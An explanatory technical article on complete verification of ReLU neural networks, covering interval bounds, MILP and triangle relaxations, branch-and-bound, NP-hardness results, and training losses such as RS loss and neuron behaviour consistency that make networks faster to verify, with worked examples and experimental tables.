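# Training neural networks to be easier for complete verifiers

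## What makes exact verification of a neural network slow?

Verifying a neural network means proving that the trained network satisfies a stated property for every input in some region, or finding an input that violates it. Ordinary testing tries inputs one at a time, so it never covers a whole region. Verification borrows from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves facts about programs and circuits. One of its first realistic test cases was a set of 45 small prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions.

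Exact verifiers often run out of time. The number of neurons doesn't reliably predict when this will happen, since two networks with the same layout can differ in verification time by a factor of nearly forty. Such networks differ only in their weights, which are set by training. Researchers can therefore try to train networks that are faster to verify, if they know what makes verification slow.

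### The question and its possible answers

A network consists of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For any given network input, a ReLU is either on, passing its sum through unchanged, or off, outputting zero.

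The standard property is robustness. Take a classifier that computes one score per label, an image with correct label c, and a perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed to each pixel. The region consists of all images whose every pixel lies within ε of the original. The classifier is robust at that image if, for every wrong label j,

min over the region of (score of c − score of j) > 0.

Many other properties can be put in the same form. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows that any property made of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or" can be checked by adding a few layers that give the network a single output, then determining whether the minimum of that output is positive. A lower bound above zero is enough to prove the property, and a single input with a negative output is enough to refute it, so the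 exact minimum isn't needed.

A complete verifier (some papers say "exact verifier") always reaches one of those two results if given enough time. An incomplete verifier checks an over-approximation, which is a set that contains every output the network can produce and some that it cannot. If this set contains no violation, neither does the network. If it does contain one, the violation may be an output the network cannot produce, so the verifier answers "unknown". Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that a complete verifier with a time limit is also incomplete in practice, although a longer limit lets it answer more queries.

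Verifiers always run under a time limit. In the field's annual contest, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, each instance has its own limit, and a timeout scores zero, the same as an "unknown". (They also warn that many verifiers reason about real numbers while the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, so results very close to the boundary are unreliable.) The usual measure is therefore verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust within the limit. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, call it "provable adversarial accuracy" and note that a network can be robust on most inputs and still have a low score because the verifier keeps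 timing out.

### Bounds on every neuron

Verifiers save most of their time by means of pre-activation bounds: for each neuron, a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the sum z that enters its ReLU, valid over the whole region. The cheapest way to get them is interval bound propagation (IBP). Suppose each output i of the previous layer lies between pᵢ and qᵢ. The smallest possible sum pairs every positive weight with the smallest input and every negative weight with the largest:

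l = bias + Σ (positive wᵢ)·pᵢ + Σ (negative wᵢ)·qᵢ

The formula for u is the formula for l with p and q swapped. The ReLU turns (l, u) into (max(0, l), max(0, u)). These values become p and q for the next layer, and the calculation repeats up to the output.

If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is on over the whole region and outputs z. If u ≤ 0, it is off and outputs zero. Either way, the neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat it as a linear function. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier may have to consider both the on and off cases.

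A network small enough to work through by hand has one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x).

The property to prove is that y is positive, which is true because y equals 0.1 up to x = −0.5, climbs to 0.6 at x = 0, and stays there. The bounds are (−0.5, 1.5) for the first neuron and (−1, 1) for the second, so both are unstable. Carrying the intervals on to the output gives y ≥ 0.1 + 0 − 1 = −0.9, which is too loose to prove the property. This bound assumes that ReLU(x + 0.5) = 0, which requires x ≤ −0.5, and that ReLU(x) = 1, which requires x = 1. IBP ignores that both neurons depend on the same x. Tsay (2026) explains in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* that this slack compounds from layer to layer in deeper networks.

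### An exact encoding and its relaxation

To get an exact answer one can hand the whole problem to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), which consist of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The weighted sums are linear already. Each unstable ReLU, with input z and output v, needs one extra variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

- v ≥ 0
- v ≥ z
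- v ≤ u·a
- v ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force v = z, so the neuron is on. When a = 0, the first and third force v = 0. Optimisation researchers call this a big-M encoding, after the large constant M traditionally used in place of l and u. A stable neuron doesn't need the variable a, so the MILP has exactly one 0/1 variable per unstable ReLU.

Whole-number variables are what make a MILP hard. Drop that requirement, let a be anything between 0 and 1, and an ordinary linear program remains, which solvers handle in polynomial time. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, write out the proof that the relaxed constraints amount to

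v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

On a plot of v against z, these three lines enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), hence the name triangle relaxation. The ReLU follows the two lower edges and cannot produce any other point in the triangle. The triangle's area is −l·u/2, so it shrinks quickly as the bounds tighten and vanishes when either bound reaches zero.

In the small example, the relaxation gives a tighter bound than IBP, but the bound is still too loose. The output y is smallest when ReLU(x + 0.5) is as low as possible and ReLU(x) is as high as possible. The triangle for ReLU(x) allows values up to (x + 1)/2. At x = −0.5 this limit is 0.25, which corresponds to a = 0.25, meaning the neuron is one quarter on. The relaxed minimum is therefore 0.1 + 0 − 0.25 = −0.15. The true minimum is 0.1, but a verifier that uses only the relaxation cannot determine whether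 y is positive.

Fast modern verifiers often avoid the linear program as well. They keep the upper edge of the triangle and replace the two lower edges with a single line v ≥ αz, where the verifier can tune the slope α between 0 and 1. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes this scheme as the state of the art. Propagating these lines through the layers takes little computation and suits graphics processors. The resulting bounds still come from a relaxation, so the same kind of gap remains.

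### Branch-and-bound

Completeness comes from a search. In the form that Bunel and colleagues give it, adapted to a yes-or-no question, the loop starts with a list that holds one problem, the whole region with no ReLU fixed, and runs as follows:

1. Take a problem from the list and pick one of its unstable ReLUs.
2. Split the problem in two: one half adds z ≤ 0 and v = 0, the other adds z ≥ 0 and v = z.
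3. For each half, compute a lower bound on the output from the relaxation, and evaluate the real network at some promising input.
4. If that input gives a negative output, stop and return it as a counterexample.
5. If the lower bound is above zero, discard the half. Otherwise put it on the list.
6. If the list is empty, the property holds. If not, go back to step 1.

MILP solvers run a general-purpose version of this loop on the variables a. A verifier can also split the input region. Bunel and colleagues found that this works well for networks with few inputs but is inadequate for large ones such as image classifiers, where splitting on ReLUs works better.

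In the example, a single split at x = 0 is enough to prove that y is positive. Where x ≤ 0, ReLU(x) is zero, so y = 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5), which has a minimum of 0.1. Where x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) is x, so y = 0.1 + x + 0.5 − x = 0.6.

If the verifier had split on ReLU(x + 0.5) instead and kept the old bounds (−1, 1) for the other neuron, the relaxed minimum would still be −0.15 in both halves, so the split would not have helped. Recomputing the bounds after that split raises the minimum to 0.1 in both halves. The choice of neuron therefore matters, which is why *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats it as decisive for the speed of the search. Recomputing bounds also matters, but it takes a lot of computation in large networks. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing implementations therefore fix the bounds of the inner layers once at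 the start.

An older family of verifiers is based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which couples a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for arithmetic. Katz, Barrett and colleagues built one such verifier, *Reluplex* (2017), for the collision-avoidance networks. It keeps a tentative value for every variable even while some constraints fail. It repairs the linear constraints with the simplex method (the classical algorithm for linear programs), then repairs ReLUs whose output does not match their input. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. When a branch ends in a contradiction, conflict analysis traces the contradiction back to the split that caused it, so the search can undo several splits at once. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) descends from a re-implementation of Reluplex. Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex and another SMT tool, Planet,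 are special cases of branch-and-bound, so what slows one family tends to slow the other.

### How many cases there can be

With k unstable neurons there are 2^k combinations of on and off, and in the worst case the search visits all of them. In the example, two unstable neurons give four combinations, but only three can occur, since no x is both below −0.5 and above 0. The search didn't have to check those three separately, because splitting on one neuron was enough.

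In practice, searches also stop before trying every combination. Each collision-avoidance network has 300 ReLUs, so there are about 2 × 10^90 possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved one property on 41 of these networks, using about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours of computing in total, while four more networks timed out. They often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs fixed all the others.

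When early stopping fails, extra time hardly helps. In 2025, Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier, on a network with five layers of 100 ReLUs that classifies MNIST handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. At ε = 0.026, the verifier proved 33% of images robust with a limit of 10 seconds, 35% with 30 seconds and 40% with 2,000 seconds. Attacks showed that at most 90% could be robust, so half of the images were still undecided at the longest limit. Such a small gain from 200 times as much time is about what one would expect if each further level of splitting can double the number of subproblems.

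Complexity theory explains why nobody has found a way around this. Katz and colleagues argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves any NP-complete problem quickly on every instance, and a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the proof. They also showed that the result holds even for networks with a single hidden layer, one output, and weights and biases limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value.

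Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) later proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that exact verification is NP-complete even for networks with a single input and only four neurons per layer, provided they may be deep. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that the most naive method, listing all the linear pieces of the network's function, is essentially optimal in the worst case under a standard assumption. Soltanalian (2026) proved in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that worst-case hardness persists when small random noise perturbs every weight and bias, so it does not depend on unlikely coincidences among the weights.

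These results are about the worst network someone could construct. They don't imply that a network from a given training run is hard to verify, as Soltanalian explicitly notes. The proof by Sälzer and Lange also helps identify easy networks. Fixing the state of every ReLU leaves only a linear program, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed constant. Stable ReLUs count as linear, so a huge network with only a handful of unstable neurons is easy in the same sense.

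### Where the time goes

The running time is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the time each one takes. Training can affect it through the number of unstable neurons, the tightness of the bounds, and the number of variables and constraints in each subproblem.

The number of unstable neurons sets an upper limit on the number of cases (an activation function with more than two linear pieces adds further cases per neuron). Xiao and colleagues' intuition is that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 are unstable, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable. Measurements in the 2019 version of Tjeng and colleagues' paper are consistent with this. They used a MILP verifier on MNIST classifiers with ε = 0.1 and a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. Some of the networks were trained adversarially, which fits the network to attacked images, and others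 with certified training, which minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable (mean) | Labels ruled out by bounds alone (mean) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 s |
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 s |
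| Fully connected, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| Fully connected, certified | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.4 s |

The two small convolutional networks have identical layouts, but the one with 4.5 times as many unstable neurons took 39 times as long to verify. Network size alone doesn't explain the times, since the largest network in the table was faster to verify than the one with 500 ReLUs. The number of unstable neurons doesn't fully explain them either. The last network has slightly fewer than the large convolutional one but took nearly seven times as long, perhaps because its bounds never ruled out any label in advance. Because the table covers only five networks, which differ in several respects at once, it supports little more than a correlation between unstable neurons and verification time.

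Tjeng and colleagues have cleaner evidence on the tightness of bounds, because they changed only the bounds and kept the network the same. On the small convolutional network with certified training, the full verifier needed an average of 1.9 search nodes per image. When it computed bounds for arbitrary images instead of the small region around the given one, it needed 650 nodes, and the search time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. Replacing each pair (l, u) with the symmetric pair (−M, M), where M is the larger of −l and u, raised the average to 1,279 nodes and the total time per image from 3.5 seconds to well over an hour. Tighter bounds also help current verifiers. Zhou and colleagues tightened the inner-layer bounds inside α,β-CROWN during the search and cut the number of subproblems by up to 96% on some benchmarks. The effects of tightness and stability are hard to separate, though, because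 a loose bound can make a neuron that never switches count as unstable.

The time needed to solve a single subproblem depends on the number of variables and constraints. Bunel and colleagues identify the time spent solving linear programs, which grows with the network, as a bottleneck. Verifiers that propagate bounds instead have a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues describe a network with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable, where recomputing every bound can take 10 seconds per subproblem. At that rate, a thousand subproblems take almost three hours. Weights that are exactly zero drop out of the constraints, which makes each linear program easier to solve even if no neuron becomes stable.

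### The price of stability

The example also shows what stability can cost. Add 1 to both biases:

y = 0.1 + ReLU(x + 1.5) − ReLU(x + 1).

The bounds are now (0.5, 2.5) and (0, 2). Both neurons are always on, so the encoding needs no 0/1 variable, and one linear program returns the exact minimum, 0.6, without a split. (IBP carried through to the output would give −1.4, which is worse than before, because stable neurons can still have wide intervals.) But y is now 0.6 for every x, so the network has lost the ramp between −0.5 and 0, which was all it computed.

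The loss is total because the region covers the network's entire input range. An image classifier has many small regions, one around each image, and a ReLU can be stable in every one of them while being on for some images and off for others. So a real network can gain stability and keep some of its usefulness. How much it keeps has to be measured, and the loss of accuracy can be large. Liao and colleagues include a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, trained to be easy to verify, for the CIFAR-10 dataset of small colour photographs. At a radius of ε = 8/255, α,β-CROWN decided every image, taking 2 seconds on average, but the network classifies only 29% of images correctly. A network on the same dataset with 16,634 ReLUs and no such training reaches 78%, but a fifth of its images stay undecided even with a limit of 2,000 seconds and a radius of only 2/255. The fourfold difference in radius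 accounts for part of the accuracy gap, since robustness to larger changes is harder to train for.

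## How can a training loss make ReLUs stable?

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights slightly to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network does on training examples. So the most direct way to get more stable ReLUs is to add a term to the loss that is high when ReLUs are unstable. Xiao and colleagues did this in 2018 with a term they named ReLU stability loss, or RS loss. They compute it from the bounds around each training image separately, so a ReLU can still be on for some images and off for others.

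### From a count to a slope

If neither bound is zero, the product sign(u)·sign(l) is 1 for a stable ReLU and −1 for an unstable one. Subtracting this product from the loss would in effect penalise the number of unstable ReLUs, but gradient descent could not minimise this penalty. The sign function is constant except for a jump at zero, so a tiny change to a weight almost never changes the number of unstable ReLUs, and the penalty's derivative is zero almost everywhere.

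Xiao and colleagues replace the count with a smooth function. For one ReLU,

RS loss = −tanh(1 + u·l).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, steeply around zero and almost flat beyond about ±3. If the bounds have opposite signs, u·l is negative and the loss rises towards 1. If they have the same sign, the loss falls towards −1. The added 1 puts the steepest point at u·l = −1, where the ReLU is unstable.

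The triangle relaxation of an unstable ReLU has area −l·u/2, so lowering the ReLU's RS loss is the same as shrinking its triangle.

Xu, Mozumder and colleagues, in *Training for Verification*, write the whole training objective as

L = L_T + w·Σ −tanh(1 + u·l),

where L_T is the ordinary training loss, the sum runs over all ReLUs, and w sets how much stability counts against accuracy. Xiao and colleagues used adversarial training for L_T. By default, the code that Xiao and colleagues released also adds an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the weights. They gave every ReLU the same w and searched for a suitable value in each setting, ending up with about 0.0001 for MNIST and 0.001 to 0.002 for CIFAR-10.

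### How gradients pass through the bounds

The training loss can use these bounds only if they can be differentiated with respect to the weights. Exact verifiers usually get their bounds by solving linear programs or MILPs, which is hard to fit into a training loop. IBP only multiplies, adds and takes maximums with zero. Tsay points out that the network's forward pass consists of the same operations, so software that differentiates the network can also differentiate its bounds.

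The slope of the RS loss is −u/cosh²(1 + u·l) with respect to l and −l/cosh²(1 + u·l) with respect to u. For a ReLU with bounds l = −1 and u = 2, these slopes are −0.84 and 0.42. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it pushes l up and u down. The push on l is twice as strong because l is half as far from zero as u.

The bias enters both bounds equally, so its slope is −0.84 + 0.42 = −0.42. A training step therefore raises the bias, which shifts the whole range towards "always on". A positive weight wᵢ multiplies pᵢ in the formula for l and qᵢ in the formula for u, so its slope is −0.84·pᵢ + 0.42·qᵢ. The values pᵢ and qᵢ come from the bounds of the previous layer, and the chain rule extends the calculation back to the first layer. A neuron deep in the network can therefore become stable because weights or biases changed several layers earlier.

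The extra pass slows training. Adding RS loss multiplied training time by 1.5 to 2.4 in the small networks that Tsay trained, which had at most five hidden layers of 25 neurons.

Because IBP's intervals are never too narrow, the penalty applies to every ReLU that can switch. It also applies to ReLUs that only appear unstable because their bounds are loose, which constrains the network for no benefit.

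### Improved interval arithmetic

To reduce that waste, Xiao and colleagues devised a tighter version of IBP, which they call improved interval arithmetic (ordinary IBP is "naive" interval arithmetic in their paper). Their example has one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons, and an output that adds them:

y = ReLU(x + 2) + ReLU(−x + 2).

Naive interval arithmetic gives [2, 3] for the first neuron and [1, 2] for the second, so the output interval is [3, 5]. Both lower bounds are positive, so both ReLUs are always on and pass their inputs through unchanged. The output is therefore y = (x + 2) + (−x + 2) = 4 for every x. The naive interval is wider because it doesn't account for x cancelling.

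The improved method performs this cancellation wherever it can. At each layer, it splits the incoming weights into those from always-on neurons and those from all others. An always-on neuron is linear, so the method multiplies the weights going into it by the weight coming out of it, then sums these products across the always-on neurons to get direct weights from the layer before. In the example, the direct weight of x is 1·1 + (−1)·1 = 0. The method pairs positive weights with one end of each interval and negative weights with the other only after this sum. The remaining neurons contribute through their ordinary intervals. If neurons in the earlier layer are also always on, the same substitution can be repeated further back, possibly to the input.

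The improved method doesn't directly help with unstable neurons. In the earlier example, y = 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), both ReLUs are unstable, so the method returns the same useless bound of −0.9 as IBP. But each neuron that training makes permanently active can tighten the bounds of later layers.

Xiao and colleagues compared the unstable ReLU counts from the naive and improved methods with those from an exact verifier, using an MNIST network at ε = 0.1. All three counts agreed in the first layer, where interval bounds are exact because pixels vary independently. In the third layer, the exact verifier found an average of 32 unstable ReLUs per image, compared with 43 for the improved method and 70 for the naive one. The improved method needs more memory and time because it multiplies whole matrices by each other, and the number of these multiplications grows with the square of the depth.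 Xiao and colleagues had to reduce the batch size from 128 images to 16 to use it on CIFAR-10, and they went back to naive intervals for their larger networks.

### What the loss rewards

Four pairs of bounds show how well the formula matches the goal.

| Bounds (l, u) | State | u·l | RS loss | Slope in l | Slope in u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | unstable | −2 | 0.76 | −0.84 | 0.42 |
| (0.5, 2) | stable | 1 | −0.96 | −0.14 | −0.04 |
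| (−0.1, 0.1) | unstable | −0.01 | −0.76 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| (−10, 10) | unstable | −100 | 1.00 | about 0 | about 0 |

The loss behaves as desired in the first two rows. It strongly pushes the unstable neuron towards stability and weakly pushes the stable one further from zero, which leaves some margin for images outside the training set.

The neuron in the last row, with bounds (−10, 10), has the highest possible loss, but tanh is so flat there that the slope is below 10⁻⁸⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. The slopes are already down to about one millionth at (−3, 3). The loss also has almost no gradient at (−0.5, 20), even though raising the bias by just 0.5 would make that neuron always on.

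Wide bounds are common when the region is large or the network is deep. In 2026, Tsay tested RS loss on small networks trained to approximate a function, using the function's entire input range as the region. With five hidden layers and a wavy test function, even the largest weight on the loss reduced the mean number of unstable ReLUs only from 125 to 120, and still no MILP finished within the 1,800-second limit. Tsay attributes this to a weak gradient signal and proposes penalising the distance between zero and the nearer bound instead.

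The third row shows a different mismatch. A neuron with bounds (−0.1, 0.1) still needs a 0/1 variable, yet its loss is −0.76, the same as for a neuron with one bound at zero. If m is the centre of the range and r is half its width, then u·l = m² − r², so training can lower the loss by moving the centre away from zero or by narrowing the range. The neuron is stable only if r ≤ |m|. When m is exactly zero, the gradient with respect to m is also zero, so training on this loss only narrows the range.

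Narrowing a neuron's bounds can even lower the RS loss without helping the verifier. Because ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive number c, dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. A neuron with bounds (−1, 2) then has bounds (−0.1, 0.2), and its RS loss drops from 0.76 to −0.75. But the neuron is still as unstable as before, and the larger outgoing weights magnify its smaller triangle back to its old effect. An ℓ1 penalty discourages this rescaling because it grows with the outgoing weights. How much training lowers the loss this way is an empirical question, to be checked by counting the ReLUs that an exact verifier finds unstable.

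### The experiments of 2018

Xiao and colleagues trained pairs of networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each network had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. The control in each pair was trained with adversarial training and several other aids to verification, including ℓ1 regularisation and the pruning of small weights. The other network was trained the same way but with the addition of RS loss with improved intervals, so the difference between them isolates the effect of RS loss. Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier ran on eight processor cores with a limit of 120 seconds per image. Each cell below gives the control first and the RS network second.

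| Dataset and ε | Standard accuracy (%) | Verified accuracy (%) | Unstable ReLUs (mean) | Mean solve time (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94 → 98.68 | 91.58 → 94.33 | 278 → 101 | 6.43 → 0.49 | 13× |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40 → 98.10 | 86.45 → 89.79 | 198 → 108 | 9.41 → 1.13 | 8× |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75 → 97.33 | 77.99 → 80.68 | 161 → 102 | 11.80 → 2.78 | 4× |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64 → 61.12 | 45.53 → 45.93 | 360 → 234 | 21.75 → 13.50 | 1.6× |
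| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69 → 40.45 | 7.09 → 20.27 | 666 → 54 | 82.91 → 22.33 | 3.7× |

On MNIST this is a good tradeoff, since the search ran 4 to 13 times faster and the network lost less than half a point of standard accuracy. The unstable counts in the table were computed by the verifier, so training did more than rescale neurons. A heavier weight on the loss had a larger effect. At ε = 0.1 and w = 0.0005, about four times the weight used in the first row, the network had 16% as many unstable ReLUs as the control and the verifier solved it 65 times faster, but standard accuracy fell by one point.

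The method worked less well on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255, standard accuracy fell by 3.5 points while verified accuracy rose by only 0.4. Xiao and colleagues suspect that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier needs more unstable ReLUs than an MNIST one. Certified training methods had already achieved higher verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at both radii.

The speedups cover only the solver's search. Before searching, the verifier computes its bounds and builds the MILP, and RS loss shortens that stage much less. For MNIST at ε = 0.1, building took 9.6 seconds per image for the control and 5.0 for the RS network. Including this time reduces the speedup from 13x to about 3x. Across all three MNIST radii, the speedup with building included is between 2.4x and 3x, and on CIFAR-10 it is between 1.3x and 2.6x. However, the treatment of timeouts understates the speedup, because an image that times out counts as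 120 seconds however long it would really have taken, and the control timed out more often.

In larger networks, the verifier spends almost all its time building the problem rather than searching. Xiao and colleagues also trained a network with four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 512 neurons. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, it had only 120 unstable ReLUs per image, and the verifier took 157 seconds to build each problem and 0.27 seconds to search. At ε = 0.3, the network had 251 unstable ReLUs, and the verifier left 24% of images undecided.

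The quality of the intervals mattered a lot in some settings. Xiao and colleagues repeated the small-network experiments with naive intervals during training. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the result was nearly as good as before, with the same verified accuracy and a solve time just under a second. At ε = 0.2, the network had more unstable ReLUs (217) and lower verified accuracy (85.5%) than the control. Loose bounds push the penalty onto the wrong neurons and into the flat part of tanh, and either effect could explain the failure.

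The number of unstable ReLUs alone doesn't determine the solve time. The RS networks for MNIST at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3 have almost the same number of unstable ReLUs, but the second network takes nearly six times as long to verify. The CIFAR-10 network for ε = 8/255 has half as many as either, yet takes 22 seconds. Xiao and colleagues also saw individual images with few 0/1 variables that took the solver a long time, and they had no explanation.

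Later tests with newer verifiers gave mixed results. Xu and colleagues (2024) measured speedups of up to 14 times with no loss of standard accuracy. However, in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that RS loss left a large MNIST network with practically no stable neurons at ε = 0.3.

### More proofs, less robustness

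The last row of the table looks paradoxical. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, RS loss nearly tripled verified accuracy but lowered standard accuracy by ten points and also lowered accuracy under attack. Xiao and colleagues measured accuracy under attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), which here takes 40 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the loss, without leaving the region.

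| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Control (%) | With RS loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 50.69 | 40.45 |
| Correct under PGD attack | 31.28 | 26.78 |
| Correct, and verifier found no counterexample | 33.46 | 22.74 |
| Proved robust within 120 seconds | 7.09 | 20.27 |
| Undecided at 120 seconds | 26.37 | 2.47 |

Verified accuracy is the third row minus the fifth. RS loss lowered the third row by about 11 points, because the network became worse at the task and easier to fool. It lowered the fifth by about 24 points, because the verifier finished in time on far more images. Verified accuracy therefore rose by 13 points. The verifier can prove the RS network robust on more images, though the network may well be robust on fewer.

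The figures don't show which network is more robust. The control's true robust accuracy lies between 7.09%, the share of images proven robust, and 31.28%, the share that survived the PGD attack. For the RS network the range is narrower, from 20.27% to 22.74%, which means that between 76% and 85% of the images that survived the attack are truly robust. If that ratio also held for the control, which isn't guaranteed, a rough estimate of its robust accuracy would be between 24% and 27%, slightly higher than the RS network's.

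For MNIST at ε = 0.1 there is no such tension. Accuracy under attack was 95.12% for the control and 95.13% with RS loss, while the share of inputs the verifier left undecided dropped from 2.87% to 0.05%. That drop accounts for almost all of the gain in verified accuracy.

A better verifier or a longer time limit could raise the CIFAR-10 control's verified accuracy by up to 24 points, but the RS network's by at most 2.5.

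## Can neurons be stabilised without computing bounds?

RS loss penalises intervals, which can be so loose in deep networks that it penalises the wrong neurons. Two other training methods do not use intervals. Neuron behaviour consistency (NBC), from Liu and colleagues, compares a network's activations on a training image with its activations on a slightly altered copy. The older maximum-margin regularisation measures how far an image is from the nearest input at which a ReLU switches.

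### Comparing an image with a neighbour

Let x be a training image and x′ a neighbour, meaning any image in the region around x. A neuron is consistent if its pre-activation has the same sign on both. Liu and colleagues' goal is to maximise the number of consistent neurons at whichever neighbour has the fewest. Like the count of unstable ReLUs, this number has no useful gradient, so they replace it with cosine similarity. If the vectors v and v′ hold all the pre-activations of one hidden layer on x and on x′, then

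cos(v, v′) = (v · v′) / (|v|·|v′|).

This is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, and it falls as the angle between them grows. The score for the whole network is

S(x, x′) = Σ cos(vᵢ, v′ᵢ) / 2^rᵢ − KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)),

where the sum runs over hidden layers and rᵢ ranks them by size, with 1 for the smallest. In a network with layers of 3,136, 1,568 and 100 ReLUs, the weights are therefore 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Liu and colleagues reason that stability in a small layer helps constrain the rest of the network, while the large layers extract complex features and lose more from a strict penalty. When they gave all layers equal weight on a CIFAR-10 network, the share of stable neurons rose from 62% to 67% and accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

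The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the predicted label probabilities on x and x′ differ. The full training loss is the ordinary classification loss minus β times the lowest value of S over all neighbours, where β sets the weight given to consistency.

Finding that lowest value exactly is as hard as verification, so training uses a PGD attack on S instead, with ten steps of size ε/10 from a random neighbour. The random start is necessary because S is at its maximum when x′ = x, where its gradient is zero. The method doesn't require code to compute bounds, but every step requires another forward and backward pass through the network.

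### What two points can miss

A high cosine similarity doesn't mean that the signs agree. It is 0.9998 for v = (10, 0.1) and v′ = (10, −0.1), although the second neuron has switched, and only 0.2 for v = (1, 10) and v′ = (10, 1), where no neuron has switched. Maximising it favours layers whose pre-activations move little compared with their overall size. This makes switching rarer in general, but the neurons closest to zero, which switch most easily, contribute least to the score.

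Counting signs directly would still miss some unstable neurons. For example, two neurons with pre-activations x + 0.5 and −x + 0.5 are both positive at the input x = 0. In the region from −1 to 1, the first turns negative only below −0.5 and the second only above 0.5, so no single neighbour switches both. Even a perfect search would report only one inconsistent neuron, while the verifier would have to handle two unstable ones.

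Agreement among samples therefore doesn't prove that a neuron is stable across the whole region. The later proof is still sound, because the verifier computes its own bounds after training. An unstable neuron that the samples miss only makes verification slower. RS loss makes the opposite error, penalising some neurons that never switch. NBC doesn't penalise those neurons, but the verifier may still have to treat them as unstable if its bounds are loose.

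### Results on MNIST

Liu and colleagues compared NBC with RS loss and two kinds of adversarial training, ordinary PGD training and TRADES. TRADES penalises differences between the predictions on an image and on an adversarially perturbed copy of it. This penalty is like NBC's last term, so TRADES is the best available comparison for judging what NBC's hidden-layer terms add.

All three MNIST networks were trained at ε = 0.3. α,β-CROWN then had up to 120 seconds to verify each of 1,000 test images. Two networks were small, with 4,804 ReLUs each, and differed only in the size of their convolutional filters. The third had 48,064 ReLUs. Each cell below gives the share of images proved robust at ε = 0.2, the mean share of stable neurons, and the mean time per image.

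| Training | Small, 4×4 filters | Small, 5×5 filters | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC | 92.2%, 64.5%, 7.3 s | 91.8%, 68.0%, 8.7 s | 46.3%, 68.7%, 68.4 s |
| RS loss | 79.0%, 25.2%, 28.0 s | 71.8%, 20.5%, 39.1 s | 1.5%, 4.3%, 113.1 s |
| TRADES | 89.5%, 34.8%, 13.7 s | 85.6%, 27.7%, 20.8 s | 2.3%, 17.2%, 111.8 s |
| PGD training | 86.7%, 65.7%, 12.8 s | 71.3%, 66.1%, 30.2 s | 0.2%, 10.0%, 113.0 s |

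NBC's standard accuracy was within 0.3 points of the best competing method on every network. Its lead in provable robustness was largest on the large network, where the other methods left almost nothing provable. Even there, the verifier left about half of the images undecided, although PGD attacks failed on 96% of them.

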